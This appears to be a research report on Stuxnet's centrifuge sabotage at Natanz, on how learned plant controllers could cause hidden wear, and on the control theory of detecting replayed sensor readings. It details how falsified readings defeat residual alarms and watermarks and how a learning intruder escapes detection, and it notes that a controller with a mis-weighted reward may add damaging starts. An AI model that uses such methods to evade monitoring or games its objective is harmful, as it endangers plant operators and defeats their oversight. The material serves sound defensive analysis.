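# Stuxnet and the risk of equipment damage by learned plant controllers

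## Background on plant control, protection systems and wear

Stuxnet was malware that attacked the industrial computers running the uranium centrifuges at Natanz, an enrichment plant in Iran. A Belarusian anti-virus company discovered it in 2010, although somebody had uploaded an earlier version to a malware-scanning site in 2007 and nobody had recognised it. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) reconstructs two attack routines from the code, one acting on gas pressure and the other on rotor speed. Langner, a consultant on control-system security, thinks the attackers wanted rotors to break early but avoided a single large failure that would have given them away. It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. There is no public count of the controllers it infected, and the trouble at Natanz that inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. apd.cat's *Fast16, the possible precursor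 of Stuxnet that already manipulated calculations in 2005* (2026) repeats the usual description of Stuxnet as the first cyberweapon built to damage industrial equipment. Fast16 was also used for sabotage, but it targeted software, corrupting simulations of nuclear weapons, according to an analysis covered in The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026).

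Engineers wrote the control programs at Natanz by hand. Some plants are now trying out learned controllers, whose rule for choosing actions comes from training on data or in simulation. An intruder could tamper with such a controller, or its owner could give it a badly chosen objective. Which parts of the Natanz sabotage could then recur depends on how control loops work, what protection systems monitor, and how machines wear out while every reading looks normal.

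### The control loop and the layers above it

In a factory that keeps a tank of water at 70 °C, a sensor measures the temperature and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with the setpoint, or target value, and calculates a correction. An actuator, here a valve on the heating line, makes the correction. The water warms a little, the sensor sends a new value, and the cycle repeats. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on computers that run physical equipment, calls this a closed loop because the output affects the input. An open loop follows established settings without that feedback, and in manual mode people control everything.

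The controller responds only to the sensor's reading of the water temperature. If the sensor reads five degrees low, the loop will hold the tank at 75 °C while the display shows a steady 70 °C.

In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves and motors in real time. A large site has many PLCs, each controlling one part of the process. Supervisory control sits above them, gathering their data and sending them setpoints. A supervisor might lower the tank's setpoint to 55 °C overnight and raise it again before the morning shift, while the PLC adjusts the valve to match. Loops can also be nested, so that one loop's measurement determines another's setpoint. According to NIST, the cycle times of these loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

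Operators follow the process on screens, where they can also change setpoints and look up past values. The software behind these screens is often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Langner complains that non-technical writers misunderstand it. He describes it as the plant's front end for people, while the controllers underneath move the valves and motors. Stuxnet manipulated the process only through the controllers. An operator therefore sees only what the controllers report, unless somebody has installed separate instruments.

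### Protection systems

Most hazardous processes have a second set of equipment for stopping them. Langner divides industrial control into production systems and protection systems. Protection systems normally do nothing while the plant runs well, and act when they detect an abnormality that could destroy equipment or endanger people.

The best-known type is the safety instrumented system, common in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities. It has its own sensors, logic unit and actuators, and according to NIST its purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set threshold. On the water tank, this could be a second thermometer wired to a switch that cuts the heating at 85 °C, whatever the PLC is doing.

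Thresholds like that one help to enforce the operating envelope, the set of values within which a plant is approved to run. In this report, a permitted command is one that the equipment accepts and no protective limit blocks, whether or not anyone has judged it to be wise.

Protection systems differ in how independent they are of plant control. According to NIST, safety systems were historically separate, both physically and logically, from the rest of the control system. Some modern designs connect the two or put both functions in one vendor's device. This makes it easier to pass information from the safety side to the control side, but an intruder who reaches the controller may also reach the safety logic. Unit 42, a threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described tampering of this sort at US water and UK energy sites in November 2026, according to YAC News'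 *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026).

### Why a limit on each reading does not limit the total damage

Even a protection system that is entirely separate from the control system and works perfectly only compares the present value with a threshold. If the pressure in a vessel repeatedly rises to 95 per cent of the limit and falls back, the system does not trip, even after the vessel has been through ten thousand of these cycles.

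Metal fatigue is the standard example of damage that builds up in this way. Repeated loading starts microscopic cracks and lengthens them slightly with each cycle, even at stresses well below what would break the part in a single loading. The cracks remain when the machine is idle. Engineers measure how many cycles a metal survives at a given load by cycling test pieces until they fail, and the pieces survive fewer cycles at heavier loads.

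Real machines see a mixture of loads, so designers need a way to add them up. The usual one is Miner's rule:

D = Σ nᵢ / Nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of cycles the part has undergone at load i, Nᵢ is the number of cycles that would break it under that load alone, and D is the accumulated damage. Each cycle at load i uses up a fraction 1/Nᵢ of the part's life, and the rule predicts failure when the fractions add up to 1. Palmgren proposed the idea in 1924 for ball bearings, as *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019) recounts. Two decades later, Miner tested it on aluminium alloy specimens under various combinations of loading in *Cumulative Damage in Fatigue*.

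A shaft might have a life of 10,000 cycles at a heavy load or 100,000 at a lighter one, and have already gone through 2,000 cycles at the heavy load and 30,000 at the lighter one.

D = 2,000/10,000 + 30,000/100,000 = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5

Half the shaft's predicted life has gone. If the protective limit is set just above the heavy load, no alarm has sounded. Only one in sixteen cycles is heavy, but these cycles cause 40 per cent of the damage.

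If the total stays at 32,000 cycles but the mix changes to 6,000 heavy and 26,000 light, D becomes 0.6 + 0.26 = 0.86. The shaft is now close to the end of its predicted life, even though the highest load and the number of cycles are unchanged. An operator who watched only for peaks, or only counted cycles, would see no difference between the two histories.

In the formula, a limit on load keeps Nᵢ from falling below some minimum but does not limit nᵢ, which grows for as long as the machine runs. Bounding D requires another control, such as a cap on the number of cycles, a replacement schedule, or an inspection that finds the crack.

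The rule can be very inaccurate, though it is widely used. Hectors and De Waele (2021), in *Cumulative Damage and Life Prediction Models for High-Cycle Fatigue of Metals*, call it the universal standard for fatigue design, and leading European and British standards for steel structures have adopted it. They also note that it ignores the order of the loads. In tests, parts that carry heavy loads first and light ones later tend to fail sooner than predicted, while parts loaded in the reverse order tend to last longer than predicted. Under random loading the rule has overestimated life by a factor of ten or more, and errors that large were not rare. The 2019 paper on Gaßner curves cites damage sums at failure ranging from 0.001 to 10.

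A tenfold overestimate would mean that a part breaks at about D = 0.1, so the shaft in the example would already have failed. D therefore predicts poorly when a particular component will break. It is more useful for comparing two ways of running the same machine, though the order of loads can distort even that comparison. Miner's rule also covers only fatigue. Insulation that degrades with heat and metal that slowly deforms at high temperature follow other laws, but their damage, like fatigue, depends on the machine's history as well as on the present reading.

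### Starting and stopping

The most common everyday source of such wear is switching machines on and off. A standard electric motor may draw four to eight times its full-load current while starting, according to *Turn Motors Off When Not in Use*, a 2012 tip sheet from the US Department of Energy's Advanced Manufacturing Office. During the start, which usually takes less than two seconds, the shaft takes more than its rated torque, magnetic forces pull at the windings, and the windings and rotor heat up. Too many starts in an hour, or too little rest between them, lets heat build up until it damages the insulation and cracks the rotor cage.

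The same tip sheet encourages factories to switch motors off more often. It notes that irrigation well pumps start and stop frequently and still last 15 years or more, and that frequent starting does not significantly shorten a motor's life if it stays within the manufacturers' association's guidelines on starts per hour. The office does accept some loss of life for motors that run constantly at the top of that range. The guidelines take account of the motor's recent history by counting starts and rest periods, which a control system that enforces only a maximum current or temperature does not do.

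NREL, the US national laboratory for renewable energy, wrote in 2012 that every shutdown and restart of a power station puts large and unavoidable thermal and pressure stresses on the boiler, steam lines and turbine. The extra failures may not appear immediately. EPRI Journal's *Understanding the price of flexible operations* quotes an engineer who distinguishes cold, warm and hot starts and says that a hot start is sometimes worse for a particular component. Under Miner's rule, each kind of start therefore has its own N for each part, and an operator would need to know all of these values to track wear accurately.

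### Controllers that learn

Reinforcement learning finds a control rule by trial and error. At each step the learner receives an observation, such as a set of temperatures and prices, and chooses an action, such as switching on a boiler. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The designers decide how the reward is calculated, but they don't tell the learner how to run the plant. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and training adjusts it over a very large number of steps to increase the total reward.

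*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a working reinforcement learning controller at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. It runs a heating network with two engines that produce both heat and electricity, a gas boiler and a heat store. Every three minutes, it observes the storage temperatures, the demand for heat and power, energy prices and the state of each device. It then picks one of three settings for each of the four devices, which gives 81 possible combinations. The reward subtracts energy and maintenance costs, as well as penalties for letting the temperature stray, switching devices on and stopping an engine too soon.

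The team trained the policy in a simulator because trial and error on real boilers would be slow and would wear them. They adjusted the simulator against factory measurements until its energy totals over two days were within 6 per cent for electricity and 5 per cent for gas. A policy trained this way learns to control the simulated plant, including whatever the model gets wrong or leaves out. Each training run covered seven days, which is too short to show a crack that takes two years to grow. Wear therefore affects the score only if the designers include a penalty for it, as these did.

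The learned controller in Darmstadt works at the supervisory level, issuing on-off decisions and setpoints, while the PLC below it handles the pumps, the valves and the local temperature control. If the temperature in the buffer tank leaves its allowed range, the PLC returns control to the old hand-written rules. This fallback limits a momentary value, like the thermometer on the water tank. The team also required the controller to run each engine for at least three hours after starting it, which allows at most eight starts a day. This kind of restriction does slow the growth of n in Miner's rule.

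### Compromised and misspecified controllers

A learned controller could damage equipment in two different situations. In the first, an intruder has compromised the controller by altering its inputs, training, parameters or objective. The pressure attack at Natanz is an example from before learned control. The plant's legitimate program kept running, but it received false sensor values and its commands no longer had any effect.

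A misspecified controller involves no intruder and works as trained, but its reward omits or underweights something its owner cares about. Wear is an obvious candidate. Lademann and colleagues point out that operators can't price wear directly, as they can gas, so a designer has to choose how heavily to weigh it against money. If the weight is too low, the policy may add starts whose financial gain outweighs the wear penalty, even though no part of the system is faulty.

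Damage to the machinery may not show whether the cause was sabotage or a design mistake. An intruder who quietly lowers the penalty for engine starts and a designer who sets it too low by mistake could end up with the same policy and the same worn-out engine. Checking that the software matches the version the designers approved could expose the intruder's change but would miss the designer's mistake. Some failures fit neither description, such as a drifting sensor or a simulator that misrepresents the plant.

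### The features in question

Three features of Stuxnet might carry over to learned controllers. It caused damage that accumulated slowly through commands the equipment accepted. It monitored process conditions and began its pressure attack only when they were suitable. During that attack, it also falsified readings by replaying recorded normal values in place of the true ones. A compromised controller could in principle have each of these features. Whether a misspecified controller could produce anything similar is a separate question.

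A learned controller may also differ from Stuxnet in two ways. First, Stuxnet's makers designed the damage it caused, which required detailed knowledge of centrifuges. An optimiser might find a damaging way to run a machine that nobody designed, simply because it scores well. Second, the two may differ in actuation authority, meaning which devices a controller can move, how far and how fast, and whether anything can overrule it. A learned controller that coordinates a whole site might have more authority than a single PLC, or considerably less if it can only suggest setpoints within a narrow band.

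## What the forensic record shows about Stuxnet's sabotage

Natanz enriched uranium in gas centrifuges. Each one spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall metal rotor fast enough to separate the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so the plant piped 164 of them together into a cascade of 15 stages. Gas entered at the tenth stage. The enriched product left at one end and the depleted remainder at the other.

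Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was an obsolete design that broke often. According to Langner, Iran put up with this because it could build centrifuges faster than they crashed, and it added an unusual protection system to keep the cascades running. When a sensor detected dangerous vibration in a centrifuge, fast-acting valves isolated it. Isolating several centrifuges in the same stage raised the gas pressure in the others, so each stage also had an exhaust valve that opened when the pressure passed a setpoint. Stuxnet's earlier attack took over the controllers that ran this protection system, and its later attack took over those that set the rotors' speed.

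### The pressure attack and the speed attack

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, which the security company Symantec published in 2013, gives the most detailed account of the pressure attack. The malware began a run by recording 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then replayed in a loop. Meanwhile it used the protection system's valves to isolate 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade, including all those near the two ends but none in the feed stage. Gas kept coming in but could no longer leave by its normal routes, so the pressure rose in the centrifuges still connected.

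The exhaust valves should then have opened. Langner thinks they stayed shut because the malware had miscalibrated the pressure sensors, so the small controllers that operated the valves read any pressure as normal. He is somewhat uncertain about this step. A run ended when the pressure near the feed stage reached about five times its usual value, or after a time limit of up to two hours.

The speed attack followed in 2009 and was much simpler. The rotors normally turned at 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). Stuxnet commanded a speed of 84,600 rpm, about a third faster, for 15 minutes. About a month later, it commanded a slowdown to 120 rpm and a return to normal speed, which took 50 minutes in all. Slowing a rotor is dangerous because the IR-1 runs above several critical speeds, at which it vibrates strongly and can break. It has to pass through them on the way down and again on the way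 up.

These are the speeds that Stuxnet commanded, but the rotors may not have reached them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, point out that 15 minutes may have been too short to reach the top speed. They also think the rotors may have slowed so gradually that they lost less than 12,000 rpm in the 50 minutes. In that case, the rotors would still have been turning at around 50,000 rpm when Stuxnet commanded them to speed up again.

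### Was the damage slow?

Langner calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon" because he thinks the attackers wanted rotors to break early but not all at once. He thinks they also meant to leave Iran's engineers baffled by their own control systems. Much of his evidence is that the attackers did less damage than they could have. The malware monitored pressures and the state of the centrifuges throughout the pressure attack, which he takes as a sign that it was meant to stop before the gas solidified. Solidifying gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller at once, and engineers examining the wreckage would have found the cause fairly easily.

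During the speed attack, the malware left the cascade protection system on, so the system could still isolate any rotor that cracked. Disabling the system would have taken only a small piece of code that the attackers had already written. Langner also thinks that scheduling a second, different run a month later would have made little sense if the attackers had expected the first to destroy everything.

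He adds a strategic reason. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. He estimates that destroying all the working machines at once would have set the programme back by no more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet.

The end point of the pressure attack is harder to reconcile with this reading. McDonald and colleagues expected significant damage at five times normal pressure and thought the gas might solidify. In *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group on nuclear proliferation, estimated that normal gas pressure is 20 to 30 torr at the wall of the spinning rotor, where it is highest. A fivefold rise gives 100 to 150 torr. Uranium hexafluoride solidifies at about 130 torr at 27 °C, so the attack would have raised the pressure to that threshold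 and perhaps past it. Solid deposits would unbalance the rotor or overload its wall.

On this analysis, a run could destroy up to 30 centrifuges, or about 18 per cent of a cascade, if those in the feed stage survived. The institute suggested that the attackers may have stopped short of total destruction to avoid suspicion, although rotors that crash within two hours fail too quickly for gradual wear to be the cause.

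The high speed Stuxnet commanded was also close to the point at which a rotor would fail immediately. Albright and colleagues calculated that at 84,600 rpm the rotor wall would move at 443 metres per second, while the aluminium could withstand about 440 to 450. A rotor that reached 84,600 rpm would probably have broken apart.

"Slow" can therefore describe damage to a single rotor or to the whole plant. Langner suggests that raised pressure made rotors break early, though not necessarily during the run. This would be cumulative damage of the kind Miner's rule describes, but no published examination of a broken rotor supports it. The case for slow attrition across the plant is stronger. The pressure attack targeted six of the 18 cascades in a module, chose at random which centrifuges to isolate in most stages, and then waited weeks before trying again. The plant was used to losing centrifuges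 and would have lost more of them, a batch at a time.

### How the attacks chose their moment

The pressure attack began only after enrichment had settled into a steady state, which could take about 30 days. According to McDonald and colleagues, every cascade had to be shut down or have been running for at least three days. In addition, either at least one cascade had to have been running for more than 35 days, or the cascades' combined running time had to exceed 297 days. The valves had to have stopped changing position, and most of the pressure readings had to be within an expected range.

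The attackers had good reasons to wait until the centrifuges were full and running steadily. Langner notes that changes in pressure or speed have completely different effects on empty centrifuges, so attacking an idle cascade would have achieved little. Steady operation also made it easier to deceive operators with a recording of a few seconds, since they expected readings to change little from one minute to the next. Control theory describes more exactly when such a recording will be mistaken for live readings.

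The speed attack kept to a simpler schedule, with runs about 27 days apart, but Symantec found that the later version of the malware began its first run only after counting nearly two weeks of operation with the drives in a broad band of normal speeds. Both attacks therefore depended on the operating state, but the speed attack needed little more than the speed of the motors, while the pressure attack needed a description of the whole cascade.

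Each extra condition in the more demanding trigger made a run more likely to do damage unseen, but less likely to happen at all. Langner thinks some of the conditions for the pressure attack might have come together only very rarely.

A short trial of a controller may therefore fail to reveal sabotage. An engineer who ran an infected controller on a test bench for a week, with no gas flowing and no long operating history, would have seen the legitimate program running normally.

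### False readings

The pressure attack used two deceptions with different targets. The 21-second recording went to the plant's legitimate control program, and from there to the operators' screens and any alarms implemented in software. The miscalibration targeted the pressure controllers, which took their measurements directly from the sensors and would not have been affected by the recording. According to a Symantec summary, the malware also stopped operators from changing the valve settings during a run. An operator who became suspicious despite the recording could not have reopened the valves from the control room.

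According to Langner, the speed attack suspended the legitimate program during a run, so the program stopped updating the stored speed values. A screen connected to the controller would have kept showing the last ones. Since a rotor's speed is normally constant, a frozen reading looks the same as a normal one. Langner says the most common technical mistake about Stuxnet is the belief that the speed attack also used the recording.

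Symantec agrees with Langner about the pressure attack but only partly about the speed attack. Its engineers reported that the later version of Stuxnet recorded the drives' normal frequencies, then sent them to the supervisory software during the sabotage. This would count as replay, although it happened between the controller and the operator's computer and did not alter the controller's own inputs. Langner doubts that Natanz used that software to monitor its drives, because he could not find it in any footage of the control rooms.

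Langner is right that the 21-second loop belonged only to the pressure attack, but his broader claim that the speed attack involved no playback is disputed. On either account, the operators would have seen normal speeds. The confusion persists in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), a doctoral thesis that cites journalism for its description of operators watching weeks-old recordings while the rotors changed speed.

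Both deceptions affected only the instruments. Langner points out that staff in the cascade hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The malware also could not hide how many broken rotors the maintenance crew carried out.

### Three senses of "permitted"

People often say that Stuxnet did its damage through permitted commands, but whether that is true depends on what "permitted" means. It can mean that the device accepts the command. It can also mean that the command keeps the process within its protective limits, so a working protection system would not act. Or it can mean that the command keeps the process within the approved operating range, which is usually narrower than the protective limits.

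In both attacks, the devices worked as designed but could not distinguish harmful instructions from useful ones. The valves closed on command, the pressure controllers accepted their new calibration, and the drives accepted their new speeds. Langner stresses that at this level Stuxnet exploited only legitimate product features, not programming errors.

The pressure attack failed the other two tests. The true pressure exceeded the setpoint at which the exhaust valves should have opened, and sensors elsewhere in the cascade would have raised an alarm if the malware had not tampered with them too. The limits failed to block the commands only because the protection system was reading a false pressure. Five times normal pressure was also far outside the range in which anyone would choose to run a cascade.

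The speed attack is harder to classify. A speed of 84,600 rpm was plainly outside normal operation, especially since Albright and colleagues report that Iran often ran its centrifuges slightly below their nominal speed to reduce breakages. The slowdown is less clearly abnormal, because operators also slow centrifuges down. But they normally empty them first, since a rotor that slows with gas inside can become unbalanced and crash.

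Stuxnet left on the cascade protection system, which would contain a broken rotor, and Langner treats this as a sign of restraint. But Albright and colleagues note that the malware switched off the warnings and safety controls in the drives, which were meant to alert operators to a change of speed. Those alerts might have revealed why a rotor broke. It is not publicly known whether any independent system at Natanz limited rotor speed.

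| Sense of "permitted" | Pressure attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| The device accepted the command | Yes | Yes |
| The process stayed inside protective limits | No, but false readings kept the protection from acting | Unclear: cascade protection stayed on, drive warnings were off |
| The process stayed inside the approved range | No, with pressure up to five times normal | No, with speed a third above normal |

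Stuxnet is therefore good evidence that industrial devices will carry out harmful commands, but not that a machine can be ruined while every true reading stays within its approved range. The worn shaft and the frequently started motor, neither of which required an attacker, are better examples of such damage.

### What the code cannot settle

Malware analysts can read a program's instructions, work out what it would do to a given type of equipment, and infer from its design what its makers wanted. Independent teams using this approach agreed on most of the pressure attack at Natanz. But the code refers to valves and sensors mainly by number and label, so analysts have to judge what each one does in the real plant.

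Analysts disagree about what one group of valves did. McDonald and colleagues thought they controlled the flow into each stage. Langner thought the first fifteen relieved excess pressure, because a screen filmed in the control room showed gas flowing outwards through them. The Institute for Science and International Security also placed most of this group on the line through which a cascade empties. If Langner is right, the attack depended on keeping these valves shut, so he needed the miscalibrated sensors to explain why they stayed shut.

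Analysts have also revised their conclusions. The 2010 samples contained the pressure attack in a form that did not run, and Symantec concluded that someone had deliberately disabled it. Langner (2011) found this implausible, suggesting that a missing block of data might belong to the plant's own software and that the few errors in the code were to be expected from rushed work. The older version, which McDonald and colleagues analysed in 2013, contained the complete attack and built the missing block itself. Langner now accepts that the later version no longer executed the attack.

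He had also got the order of the attacks wrong. He first assumed that they ran together, and then that the simple speed attack came before the elaborate pressure attack, but the pressure attack came first. Inferences about intent need at least as much caution, since they depend on guessing what the attackers would have done if they had wanted something else.

Researchers can learn from a copy of Stuxnet what it would have ordered the drives to do, but not whether any rotor at Natanz broke as a result. To find out about damage, they have had to rely on reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant.

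### How many centrifuges did Iran lose?

The usual estimate that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who used the IAEA's quarterly counts of installed and enriching cascades. The number of centrifuges at the Natanz plant peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module, or 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and inferred that these had broken.

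Centrifuges at Natanz also broke without malware. Officials close to the IAEA put the failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year, or nearly 870 machines at a plant of that size. Losing 1,000 in a few months would be slightly more than the plant would normally lose in a whole bad year. This is unusual enough to need an explanation, but it doesn't point to a single cause.

Albright and colleagues found a faulty batch of components or poor assembly a less convincing explanation, partly because neither would explain why the affected module had run well at first. But they could not confirm that the plant used the types of drive that Stuxnet looked for, and even the IAEA did not know which drives it had. The module had also had problems since at least August 2009. They called their assessment preliminary and put a question mark in its title. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted only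 to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

There is even less evidence about the pressure attack. The Institute for Science and International Security noticed that up to 20 per cent of centrifuges crashed in the plant's early days, close to the 18 per cent it had calculated for the attack, but conceded that incompetent operation could have caused as many crashes.

Others doubt that Stuxnet achieved much. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, points out that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms. This growth is a strong argument against the claim that Stuxnet crippled the programme. It is weaker evidence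 of how many rotors broke, because a plant with thousands of spares can lose many and still increase its output.

The estimate of 1,000 centrifuges is best treated as a plausible upper-end figure for the damage from the speed attack, not as a measurement. Later writers have often dropped the qualifications. Aanonsen cites it as an estimate of how many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed, while warning that the sources on the operation are opaque and selective.

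### Can others copy it?

WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) calls Stuxnet a blueprint that others could follow. *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, September 2026) reported that a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code had appeared on the software-sharing site GitHub.

Langner has made the most careful case for this view. He grants that the attack fitted only one plant, but thinks its tactics would work in many others. Power stations, substations and chemical plants buy standard control products from a handful of vendors and often set them up in similar ways, so an engineer who knows one such plant knows much about the others. Attackers could therefore use a cruder, less reliable method against many sites at once. Langner also estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding it, an expense that an attacker who wanted publicity could avoid.

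Much of the opposing evidence also comes from Langner's analysis. Whoever planned the pressure attack knew how the sensors, valves and pressure controllers at Natanz fitted together, even though Iran kept the details of the plant's controllers secret from international inspectors. Langner concludes that the planners must also have tested both attacks on a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with uranium hexafluoride, because tests on empty centrifuges would have misled them. He thinks criminals and terrorists could not set up such a test site.

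Despite this work, the result was fragile. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner thinks either change would have made the pressure attack useless. A small oversight could also have crashed the control program and alerted the engineers. The speed attack required less knowledge of the plant, but it also depended on finding enough drives of particular makes, so a module with other drives might have been unaffected.

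These points are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Langner's argument is persuasive for open, crude attacks on common equipment, where an attacker can tolerate failures and doesn't mind being noticed. Stuxnet's attackers needed the plant intelligence, the test cascade and the exact match to one configuration to make the damage look like bad luck. Publishing the source code does not make that kind of attack much easier, because the code does not reveal how some other machine fails or what its operators would regard as normal. A learned controller might make it easier, since training has already given it some of that knowledge, and experiments on tampering could test whether it does.

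## What control theory shows about falsified readings

An operator who sees only normal readings has little reason to doubt them. Software can check them more strictly by predicting each reading from the plant's recent behaviour and raising an alarm when the two differ greatly. Control theorists have worked out when such an alarm would detect a replayed recording like Stuxnet's 21-second loop and when it would not.

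### The residual alarm

The standard model describes a plant with two equations:

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + wₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + vₖ

Here x is the state, a list of the quantities that determine what the plant does next, such as its temperatures and pressures, and k counts time steps. The input u is the list of commands to the actuators. Matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, and B describes how the commands change it. The sensors give a measurement y, and C describes how y depends on the state. Random disturbances to the plant are written w, and sensor noise is written v. Both follow bell curves whose spreads the engineers know.

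An estimator, usually a Kalman filter, runs the same equations in software. It uses past readings and commands to estimate the state and predict the next measurement. The residual r is the measured value minus the predicted one, and in a healthy plant it is pure noise. The usual alarm compares this number with a threshold:

g = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

S is the covariance matrix of the residual in normal operation, which shows how much each sensor's error usually varies and which errors vary together. Its inverse, S⁻¹, puts the errors on a common scale, so an error of two degrees counts for more on a precise thermometer than on a noisy one. rᵀ is r written as a row, so the product is a single number. With one sensor, g is the squared residual divided by its usual variance.

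When the plant is running normally, g follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean equals the number of sensors, so engineers can choose a threshold that gives the false-alarm rate they will accept. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, describes a common version that sums g over a window of recent steps.

### Why replayed readings pass

The water tank from earlier makes a convenient one-variable example. Let x be the water's deviation from 70 °C, and suppose that the tank keeps its heat from one step to the next, so that

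xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + wₖ

The disturbances w have a standard deviation of 1 °C, the thermometer is exact, and the controller corrects half the deviation at each step (u = −0.5x).

One day the water is 2 °C too warm. The controller commands a change of −1 °C, so the software predicts a deviation of +1 °C. A random disturbance adds 0.3 °C, so the next reading is +1.3 °C and the residual is 0.3 °C.

An intruder records these readings and replays them a week later. The controller again receives +2, commands −1 and predicts +1. The recorded +1.3 then arrives, so the residual is 0.3, as before. Every residual matches one that the healthy plant produced, so g looks normal whatever the water's real temperature is.

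When a replay begins, the estimator may hold an estimate that does not fit the recording, and this mismatch could set off the alarm. Liu and colleagues show that each step multiplies the mismatch by the matrix (A + BL)(I − KC), where L is the controller's gain, K sets how strongly the filter corrects its estimate after each reading, and I is the identity matrix. If repeated multiplication shrinks the mismatch to zero, the alarm soon sounds no more often than in a healthy plant. If the mismatch grows, the alarm will detect the replay. In the tank, the mismatch disappears after one step. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) concludes that the alarm helps against replay only in the unstable case, where the mismatch grows.

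The recording must also be made under the same operating conditions as the attack. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, who first analysed replay in this way in 2009, imagined an intruder who does not understand the plant but knows that it should be in a steady state. The abstract of a talk on the work in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares the attack to burglars replaying security video. Stuxnet's pressure attack met the requirement for matching conditions by waiting until the valves had stopped moving.

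### Adding a secret signal

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy was physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random number to each command and accounts for it when predicting the readings. Genuine readings respond to that number, but a recording contains only responses to earlier numbers.

Suppose the tank's controller had added +0.5 on the day of the recording. The reading that followed +2 would then have been 2 − 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8. On the day of the replay, the controller happens to add −0.8, so it predicts 2 − 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The recording supplies 1.8, so the residual is 1.6 instead of 0.3.

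If the watermark has a variance of 0.5, replay raises the variance of the residual from 1 to 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which doubles the average of g. A single reading is still weak evidence, because an alarm that goes off on 5 per cent of healthy readings would catch only 17 per cent of replayed ones. Averaging g over 100 readings works much better. With a threshold of 1.5 for that average, the alarm would catch about 97 per cent of replays and go off falsely in fewer than one in a thousand 100-reading windows.

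The price is that the controller now disturbs the water on purpose. The standard deviation of the temperature rises from 1.15 to 1.41 °C. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) gives the extra cost for a plant with one variable:

ΔJ = [V + B²(W + L²V) / (1 − (A + BL)²)] σ²

W and V are the weights that the operator puts on squared deviations and squared commands, and σ² is the variance of the watermark. If both weights are 1, the tank's cost rises by 80 per cent, from 1.67 to 3.00.

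A weaker watermark reduces control performance less but takes much longer to reveal falsified readings. Liu and colleagues show that the performance loss and the average rise in g are both proportional to the watermark's variance. In the tank, cutting the variance to a tenth would cut the performance loss to a tenth, but equally reliable detection would need about 5,400 readings instead of 100. Collecting them would take an hour and a half at one reading a second, or 11 days at the Darmstadt controller's three-minute interval. Each run of the pressure attack at Natanz was over within two hours.

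Liu and colleagues also describe a scheme that avoids this drawback. A filter at each sensor scrambles the readings with secret parameters, and a matching filter at the controller restores them. The parameters have to change from time to time, because a recording replayed under the same parameters it was made with would still pass as genuine.

Whether either method works depends on where the intruder is. Stuxnet ran inside the controllers at Natanz, where it could have read any secret they held. A watermark could have exposed the recording only if separate equipment had generated and checked the watermark.

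### Intruders who learn the plant

Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro found that Mo and Sinopoli's watermark detects only intruders who do not try to learn how the plant behaves (*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*). Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues analysed an intruder who tries to learn this (*Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2018).

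The basic case is a plant with one variable, xₖ₊₁ = a xₖ + uₖ + wₖ. The defender knows a, but the intruder has to estimate it. The intruder can read every measurement and command, and for the first L steps only listens and estimates a. The intruder then sends destructive commands to the plant while giving the controller readings from a simulation built on the estimate â. Adding a watermark to the commands does not help, because the intruder reads the whole command and feeds it into the simulation.

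The residual is then ordinary noise plus (â − a) times the fake reading, so the intruder's estimation error is all that the defender can detect. Khojasteh and colleagues assume that the defender checks whether the variance of the residual stays within a tolerance δ of its normal value. Over a long test, the intruder's chance of escaping detection is at least

1 − 2 / (1 + δβ)^(L/2)

where 1/β is the average squared size of the fake readings. One of their simulations used a noise variance of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a controller that removed 88 per cent of each deviation. With those settings, the formula guarantees a 90 per cent chance of escape after about 64 steps of listening and 99 per cent after about 113.

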